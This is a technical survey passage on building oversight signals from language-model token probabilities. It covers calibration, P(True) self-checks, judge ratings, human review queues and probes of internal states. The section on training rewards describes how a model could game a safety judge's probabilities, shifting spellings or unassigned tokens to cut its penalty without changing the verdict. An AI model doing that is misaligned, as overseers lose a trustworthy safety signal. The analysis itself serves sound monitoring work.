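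This kind of calibration can't correct some of the errors. A few cases with different true posteriors produced nearly identical model probabilities, and no function of those probabilities can separate them. Repeating the measurement wouldn't help much either, since variation between repeats made up less than 2% of the squared error.

Dixon also changed the prompts in 24 cases, running each version twice. With paraphrased prompts, the estimated posterior stayed within a preset margin in 94% of comparisons for one model and 100% for the other. When the evidence came before the definitions of the states, these figures fell to 71% and 81%. The calibrated estimates therefore still depended on the order in which the prompt presented the same information.

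Dixon checked that the estimates changed when the evidence did, because a method that ignored the evidence would also be stable. Leaving out evidence raised the average error by 0.17 and 0.20. In a smaller test of 12 cases, contradictory evidence moved the estimate in the right direction 96% and 100% of the time. The calibration applies only to the models, states and prompts in the experiment, and a new use would need its own reference cases.

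### Events with known odds

Games of chance provide an even simpler reference, because the right probabilities follow from the rules. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek to flip a coin, roll a die, draw a card and make seven other random choices, replying only with the result. They ran each prompt five times, then five more times with an added word or phrase such as "fair" or "uniformly at random".

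Every reply was a possible outcome, but the probabilities were far from the true ones. Both models answered "heads" all ten times, with a probability of almost 1, and both rolled a 4 all ten times. GPT-4.1 gave the 4 an average probability of 0.96, or 0.92 when the die was described as fair, although the correct value is 0.17. When DeepSeek had to draw a card uniformly at random, the average probability of the card it drew rose from 0.6 to 0.99, although a fair draw gives each card a probability of about 0.02.

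DeepSeek's recorded probabilities may not be the ones that determined its replies. Its recorded probability for a 4 averaged 0.3 with the ordinary prompt and 0.59 with the fair die. At those values, ten fours in a row would have a chance of less than one in a thousand.

In these tests, the token probability measures how certain the model is about what to write. A prompt that asks for one die roll accepts any number from 1 to 6, so a model could always write "4" and still correctly state that the chance of a 4 is one in six. If the model gives "4" a token probability of 0.96, grouping synonyms can't reduce it to the 0.17 chance of rolling a 4.

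*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts that contain the odds. In one example, someone reaches blindly into a bag with 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model has to complete the sentence with the color drawn. GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, although the correct figure is about 50%. The researchers added up the probabilities of common forms of each word, such as "red" and "Red", so the error can't be explained by probability being split between these forms.

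They tested 12 instruction-tuned models on thousands of such prompts, along with the base versions of eight of them. Instruction tuning usually moved more probability onto the two colors but also concentrated it too much on one of them. On the marble problems, it lowered the entropy by an average of 0.5 bits, while the correct distributions had an average entropy of 0.81 bits. The errors also depended on irrelevant details. When the prompt listed purple first and white second, GPT-4o mini favored purple whatever the numbers were.

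A simple rule that always assigns 70% to the more common color was closer to the correct probabilities than any of the instruction-tuned models. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the size of their errors is mainly of historical interest. The rule could be perfectly calibrated and still wrong for every bag. If half the bags contain 80% red marbles and the other half 60%, the rule's 70% matches how often red is drawn overall but not the odds for any single bag.

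## Probability-based oversight signals and how to build them

People who oversee an AI system often reduce a judgment to a short verdict, such as "True", "yes" or a rating from 1 to 5, and use the verdict's probability as the signal. A verdict has fewer possible wordings than longer text, but its probability still depends on spelling, labels, the language of the instruction and where the text appears in the conversation.

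### Asking a model whether its answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced the self-check P(True). The model first answers a question. A second prompt then shows the question and the proposed answer, lists "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ends with "The proposed answer is:". The score is the probability of A. Because the model chooses between only two labels, it doesn't divide its probability between wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

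Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, school mathematics and programming. P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5 without solved examples, but the largest model was reasonably well calibrated with 20. The examples improved calibration more than they improved the ranking of right and wrong answers, so they may mainly have taught the model how to use the labels. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, mostly on tasks with short answers.

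In a related test, a model trained on human preferences was badly calibrated, but dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. With two labels, this divides the log odds by 2.5, so a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.86. The order of the scores stays the same, so it can't improve a score that ranks answers badly.

Later researchers have calculated P(True) in several ways. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) adds up the probabilities of common spellings of "True" and compares the total with that for "False". *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) uses only the most probable spelling of each. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses the probability of the letter A, but a model's preference for that letter can distort the result. *Is model self-assessment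 enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) points out that some replies open with bold formatting or a special thinking token, so the first token contains no verdict. One of its versions of P(True) therefore searches the later tokens for "True" or "False".

Yeom and colleagues also measured how much the language of the instruction matters. They had ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answer questions in six languages, then asked each model to judge the same answers with the instruction in each language. On average, the instruction language changed AUROC by at most 0.02 and calibration error by up to 0.04. Individual scores could change far more. One correct French answer scored 1.00 with English or French instructions and less than 0.001 with Chinese or Hindi ones. The labels "True" and "False" stayed in English, and this mixture of languages may explain part of the effect.

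The score also depends on who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared scores for the same answers placed in the assistant's turn or the user's. Averaged over six instruction-tuned models, P(True) was 15.8 percentage points higher in the assistant's turn, and calibration error was 0.098 higher. The paper recommends presenting the answer as the user's. However, it tested all four options of every MMLU question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and anything that lowered an overconfident model's scores would have improved calibration. The benefit may be smaller for the answers a model chooses, which are right more often.

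A self-check requires an extra run of the model, so it should outperform the probabilities the model has already computed. Phalod compared P(True) with the length-averaged probability of the chosen option. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

| Model | Dataset | Option probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.667 |
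| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.363 |

For TinyLlama, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Describing the task as an audit raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 with the ordinary prompt to 0.620. The option's total log probability was often a better baseline than its length-averaged log probability, so the extra run is worthwhile in fewer cases.

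### Ratings from judge models

G-Eval, a widely used method for grading text with a judge model, first has the judge write out the steps of the evaluation, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. It then takes the probability of each rating *s* from 1 to 5 and calculates

score = Σ s × P(s) / Σ P(s)

If a judge gives the rating 3 a probability of 0.5, the rating 4 a probability of 0.4, and other text the remaining 0.1, the probability-weighted score is (3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.4) / 0.9 = 3.44, while the most probable rating is 3. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that scores that use the whole distribution usually did better than the top rating. In *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), weighting the ratings by probability also made it easier to separate companies on an A-list for climate disclosure from the others.

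But an average score can hide the judge's uncertainty. A judge that puts half its probability on 1 and half on 5 gives an average of 3, and so does a judge that is certain of 3. Someone deciding which texts to review also needs the variance, which is 4 in the first case and zero in the second.

Judges also prefer some numbers whatever they are grading. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure this preference by asking the judge for a random number within the rating scale, using ten wordings of the request. If the judge had no preference, every number would be equally likely. They correct the logit of each rating *y* with

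new logit(y) = logit(y) + λ × [log U(y) − log R(y)]

where R is the judge's average distribution over random numbers, U is the uniform distribution, and λ is a strength they choose using graded examples. One version puts the grading instructions before the request for a random number, in case the preference depends on the task. The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores for five judges of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Contextual calibration estimates the preference from a blank input instead.

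| Task | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Random numbers with task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.130 | 0.156 | 0.138 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.368 | 0.380 |
| Similarity of sentences | 0.619 | 0.681 | 0.715 |
| Relatedness of sentences | 0.563 | 0.628 | 0.617 |

Contextual calibration did better on two of the four tasks. Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from Llama 3.1 8B, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. Without that model, the average gain falls from 0.096 to about 0.02. The correction seems most useful for a judge that is nearly unusable without it. It also assumes that a model is biased toward the same numbers when it makes one up as when it grades a text, and the mixed results suggest that this is only partly true.

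The choice of scale can change what a rating means. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that toxicity ratings varied greatly between scales. On scales centered on zero, models tended to use 0 for "not toxic" instead of the lowest number. Rescaling ratings from a range of −3 to 3 to a range of 0 to 100 can then give a harmless text a score of 50.

Average agreement with people can hide such problems, because ratings that are too high and too low partly cancel out. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), only 20% of the judge designs that rated toxicity from 1 to 7 differed from people by more than 0.2 points on average, but 97% had a mean absolute error above 0.5 points.

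Rankings can be more stable than ratings. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had two GPT-OSS judges grade solutions to research-level mathematics problems with three different prompts, averaging 64 ratings per solution. The prompts changed the scale of the ratings, but the rankings had correlations of at least 0.91. Changing the prompt may therefore do little harm when a team reviews the worst 5% of texts, but much more when it reviews every text above a fixed rating.

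### Working through a yes-or-no score

Suppose we ask a judge whether a text is unsafe. Its first token is "Yes" with probability 0.42, "yes" with 0.08, "Unsafe" with 0.15 and "No" with 0.25, and the other 0.10 falls on tokens we haven't assigned to either verdict. We then ask whether the text is safe, and the answers that mean "unsafe" have a total probability of 0.50.

| Calculation | Score for "unsafe" | What it removes | What it assumes |
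|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" alone | 0.42 | Nothing | No other token means "unsafe" |
| "Yes" against "No" | 0.42 / 0.67 = 0.63 | The effect of probability on other tokens | The rest would divide in the same ratio |
| All listed tokens | 0.65 / 0.90 = 0.72 | Competition between the listed wordings | The classes are right, and the rest would divide in the same ratio |
| Limits without rescaling | 0.65 to 0.75 | The guess about the other 0.10 | The classes are right |
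| Average with the reversed question | 0.62 | A preference for "yes" | The preference is equally strong in both questions |

The first three scores describe the same output, but a threshold of 0.7 would flag the text only after grouping. The grouped score isn't necessarily the best, because our list has three tokens for "unsafe" and only one for "safe". If the missing 0.10 includes 0.04 for "no" and 0.03 for "Safe", the score becomes 0.65 / 0.97 = 0.67, below the threshold. We should therefore search just as carefully for alternative wordings of "safe" as for those of "unsafe". The first token can also be misleading, as in a reply that begins "Yes, this is fine to publish".

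Reversing the question helps to separate the judge's assessment of the text from a preference for "yes". If we treat them as two terms that add up, then

log odds of "unsafe", original question = assessment + preference

log odds of "unsafe", reversed question = assessment − preference

The original log odds are log(0.65 / 0.25) = 0.96, and the reversed log odds are zero. The average is 0.48, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62. The preference is also 0.48, so the original question multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 1.6. If the reversed question leaves no probability unassigned, averaging changes the limits from 0.65 and 0.75 to 0.58 and 0.63.

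This calculation can't show that a preference for "yes" caused the difference. The judge may interpret "safe" more strictly than "not unsafe", or give more weight to the first risk the question mentions. A report should therefore give the two original scores along with the average, because 0.72 and 0.50 show that the verdict depends on how the question is worded, and 0.62 alone doesn't.

### Sending uncertain answers to people

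Reviewers can usually check only a small share of outputs. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, show how the errors that remain depend on that share. If a fraction π of the answers is wrong, reviewers check a fraction *b*, and these include a fraction *R* of all the errors, then

error rate among unchecked answers = π(1 − R) / (1 − b)

In one experiment, 6.1% of answers were wrong, and checking the 5% with the lowest scores found 26% of the errors. Of the unchecked answers, 4.7% were wrong.

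AUROC can be a poor guide to choosing a score for selecting outputs to review. Gulati and Wunder prove that the share of errors found, averaged over every possible review budget, equals π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC, where π is the share of outputs that are wrong. AUROC therefore gives a budget of 80% as much weight as one of 5%, although few organizations could review 80% of outputs. For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, the probability of "yes" when the model judged its own answers had an AUROC of 0.873, compared with 0.858 for a classifier that used the model's internal state. With a review budget of 5%, however, the classifier found 40% of the errors and the "yes" score only 31%.

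The effects of wording and format on probability can fill the limited review slots with the wrong cases. The correct French answer that scored below 0.001 with Hindi instructions would go to the front of the queue, while an error with a misleadingly high score would never reach a reviewer.

Choosing a separate threshold for each prompt can limit the errors caused by its wording and format. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) calibrated a threshold for accepting Qwen3-32B's answers to MMLU questions without human labeling. The rate of false labels stayed close to the target with all three prompts tested. One prompt made the model less accurate, but this mostly meant that fewer answers passed and people had more questions to label, not that more errors were accepted.

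The best response to uncertainty depends on its cause, and isn't always human review. Goloburda and colleagues suggest looking up information or declining to answer when the model lacks knowledge, offering several answers when several are right, and asking the user for clarification when the question is ambiguous. No single score they tested was best in all these situations, so a low probability alone isn't enough to choose the next step.

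Another option is to send doubtful answers to a larger model. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with small models of 0.36 to 1 billion parameters. Average token entropy was almost zero in 32 of 35 combinations of dataset and model pair, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sending questions to a larger model when the small model's sampled answers varied raised accuracy by up to 50 percentage points.

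These results should be treated with caution. In one example, a model answered D with a reported entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples produced D, A, B, D and C. If every token had a probability above 0.999, as Mudgal reports, samples this varied would be almost impossible, so the two measurements probably came from different conditions. Some baselines were also far below chance, including 0% on a dataset with two options per question, which suggests that the software couldn't parse many of the replies. Part of the gain may have come from the larger model following the format. Each combination had only 20 to 50 questions, and Mudgal didn't compare the method with sending the same number of questions at random.

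### Tests of values and hazardous knowledge

A multiple-choice test of a model's values always produces a most probable letter, even if the model would refuse to answer or has no stable preference. Averaging over option orders removes most of the letter bias seen in the census experiment, but a model without a consistent view still gets a percentage for each option.

Adding an option such as "none of the above" may not help. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of MMLU questions with it, accuracy and calibration fell considerably. Even the largest model chose it too rarely, and showing 20 solved examples didn't improve this. A model that seldom rejects all the views offered may therefore just be avoiding that option.

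In a test of hazardous knowledge, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it can make a capable model look harmless. In the 2026 cybersecurity audit, one model scored 4% with one prompt and 95% with another. Counting refusals as wrong answers can also make the score too low, because the model may still assign the highest probability to the correct letter. An evaluator can report refusals separately and use the highest score from several reasonable readouts as the estimate of ability. The highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate ability slightly, but that is the safer error.

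### A procedure for building a signal

The experiments support the following steps for any signal based on a short verdict.

1. Decide what the verdicts mean and which tokens belong to each before looking at the results. Otherwise it is easy to pick whichever grouping makes the signal look best. Refusals and answers such as "unclear" need their own classes. A sample of written replies will show which wordings the list has missed.
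2. Record the probability that falls outside the classes, and report limits as well as a rescaled score. If the threshold lies between the limits, examine more tokens or send the case to a person. Dixon similarly recommends withholding an estimate when too little of the model's language fits the classes.
3. Reverse the question, swap any labels and try at least one paraphrase. Keep the individual scores, because a small average effect can hide large changes in single cases.
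4. Let the model write a full reply in a sample of cases and check that it agrees with the verdict from the probabilities. Frequent disagreement means that the probabilities don't predict what users will see.
5. Calibrate the final score on cases that played no part in designing it, and have people check the correct answers. In Yeom and colleagues' study, an automatic judge marked 66.0% of a sample of multiple-choice answers correct, while human reviewers accepted only 37.9%.
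6. Keep a fixed set of test cases and run them again after any change to the model, prompt or software. If the scores move, repeat the calibration.

The calibration cases should also contain a realistic share of unsafe texts. Suppose half of them are unsafe, and 62% of those that score 0.62 are unsafe. If only 1% of texts are unsafe in actual use, the same score corresponds to odds of (0.62 / 0.38) × (0.01 / 0.99), or a probability of 1.6%. This assumes that the distribution of scores within each group, safe and unsafe, stays the same. The signal may still be useful for choosing which texts to review, but a reviewer who expects most flagged texts to be unsafe will be wrong.

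### Costs and objections

Running two wordings of a question and their reversals takes four runs instead of one. Each run produces only one token, so most of the computation goes into processing the text, and the total is usually far less than for sampling 20 full replies. To save computation, a team could run all four versions only when the first score is near the threshold. That would miss cases like the French answer, whose score was extreme in every language mentioned. Running all four versions on a random sample would show how often such cases occur.

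Labeling cases can cost more than computation. Estimating an error rate of about 10% to within three percentage points takes roughly 400 labeled cases, and a new model may require another 400.

A stronger objection is that wording can itself be evidence. A judge may hesitate because a text is hard to classify, or refuse to discuss it because it is dangerous. But not all variation in wording is informative. Liang and colleagues give the example of a model that could word its answer to an opinion question in many ways but took the same stance each time. Gulati and Wunder trained a classifier on seven superficial features of written solutions to mathematics problems, such as the number of words, lines and digits. In one test, on harder problems than those it had learned from, it predicted Llama 3.1 8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.696 for the model's own "yes" score. Across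 six such tests, however, the superficial features did clearly better than the "yes" score only once and clearly worse four times.

Separating form from content is therefore better than discarding form. If some of the unassigned 0.10 in the judge's output belongs to the openings of refusals, a team can record that part as an additional variable and check whether it improves predictions on held-out cases. If, for example, 80% of the texts that the judge refuses to discuss turn out to be unsafe, a refusal should raise the estimated probability that a text is unsafe, but only because the data support it. The next model may refuse for different reasons, so the team needs to check this relationship again when the model changes.

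Averaging equally over wordings can also make a good score worse when one version of the question is clearer than the others. Held-out cases can show whether this is happening and provide better weights.

### Access to log probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the full distribution over tokens, but access to commercial models varies. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), the service returned the five most probable tokens at each position. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash returned 20 through Google's Vertex AI. The cybersecurity auditors could get none for GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 from the services they used. Access can differ between versions of a model and between services that offer the same model, so a team should confirm it before designing a signal around it.

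A short list may also leave out a rating. The ChatGPT study gave missing ratings a probability of zero, and the Gemini study gave them 0.00001. Both are guesses, because a missing token can have any probability up to that of the last token on the list. If the fifth and last token has a probability of 0.03, trying both zero and 0.03 for a missing rating shows whether it could change the decision. Software also has to find the rating's position. A judge that explains its rating may first write other numbers, as in "Step 2" or "5 charts", so the Gemini study looked for the number after "Score:".

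Sampling can replace log probabilities. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) estimated G-Eval's weighted average from about 100 replies. For a verdict with a true probability of 0.62, the typical error is about 0.11 with 20 replies and 0.05 with 100. The share of replies giving each verdict also depends on the sampling temperature. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 through a service that didn't let the experimenters set the temperature, so the sampled answers reflected the provider's default.

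The alternative that takes the least compute is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Look It Up* (2025) did this with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, using two equivalent wordings of the request, and the scores from the two wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. The scores are fairly stable by this measure, but if one wording added 0.1 to every score, the correlation would stay the same while the number of cases above a threshold could change a great deal. Agreement between the wordings also doesn't show that the stated confidence is right.

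### When confidence becomes a training reward

A score that works as a measurement can fail once a developer trains a model to raise it. Suppose an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right and the reward is the model's P(True). The model gets the highest reward by giving "True" a probability of 1, whatever the answer. If the reward is instead 1 − (p − y)², where *p* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is 0.76 at *p* = 0.6 and 0.60 at *p* = 1. This rule rewards accurate confidence, but it requires knowing which answers were right.

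Ordinary preference training may already reward confidence indirectly. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often favor confident replies whether or not they are correct, and that training against such a reward model makes a model overconfident. Consistent with this, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that calibration error on MMLU averaged about 13 percentage points higher in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, even without the chat format. Their comparison can't show which part of the training was responsible.

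A model rewarded according to a judge's probabilities can also raise its reward by changing only the form of the judge's answer. For example, a developer might train a writing model to reduce the probability that a judge answers "Yes" to "Is this text unsafe?" A text that makes the judge answer "yes" instead of "Yes" then lowers the penalty without changing the verdict. Grouping the spellings prevents this, but a text can still lower the score by shifting probability to tokens not assigned to either answer. If the 0.15 on "Unsafe" moves to unassigned tokens, the grouped score falls from 0.72 to 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67. The upper limit stays at 0.75 because it counts everything except "No" as potentially unsafe. A penalty based on that limit falls only when the judge gives a clear "No" more probability.

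Even then, the writing model could learn to produce texts that the judge wrongly rates as safe. Developers therefore need human checks or a separate signal that they don't use in training.

### Probes of internal states

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally. It doesn't use the output tokens, so it avoids the choice between "Yes", "yes" and "Unsafe", although the prompt can still affect the hidden states. Liang and colleagues found that hidden states contained useful information about correctness that token probabilities lacked.

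Gulati and Wunder compared a probe with a grouped "yes" score in the same setting. Three models answered mathematics problems and then judged whether their own answers were correct. The probe read the activity of 32 attention heads at the position where the model was about to give its verdict. The researchers chose the heads whose activity best separated right from wrong answers in the training data. The table shows the share of all errors each method found when reviewers checked 5% of the answers. The last column shows the largest share any method could have found, which is 5% divided by the error rate.

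| Model and dataset | Wrong answers | Found by "yes" score | Found by probe | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 26% | 49% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 31% | 40% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 12% | 23% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 16% | 17% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 8% | 10% | 10% |

The probe did better in every case, with the smallest gain where the "yes" score was already close to the maximum. For Llama on MATH, almost every answer the probe selected was wrong, which is the best possible result at that budget.

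The comparison favors the probe, because it learned from thousands of labeled answers while the "yes" score used none. Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that a fairer test would train a classifier on the "yes" score, superficial features and other information from the output. The probe's advantage also depended on the task. When they gave the models five more attempts at 10% of GSM8K problems and took a majority vote, choosing the problems with the probe raised Llama's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points more than choosing them with the "yes" score. For Gemma, the two methods gave the same accuracy.

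The probe was also less reliable outside its training conditions. A probe trained on one dataset and tested on the other had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.27 lower than one trained on the target dataset. In five of six tests, the "yes" score, which needs no training, did better than the transferred probe and would have been the better choice for a team without labeled cases from its own setting. The datasets also differed in the numerical precision of the models and the maximum length of the answers, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the drop in AUROC.

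It is also unclear what the probe learned. A model's verdict on its own answer is usually correct, so a probe trained to detect correct answers may only have learned to detect the verdict the model was about to output. To tell these apart, researchers would need to test the probe on cases where the model's verdict is wrong.
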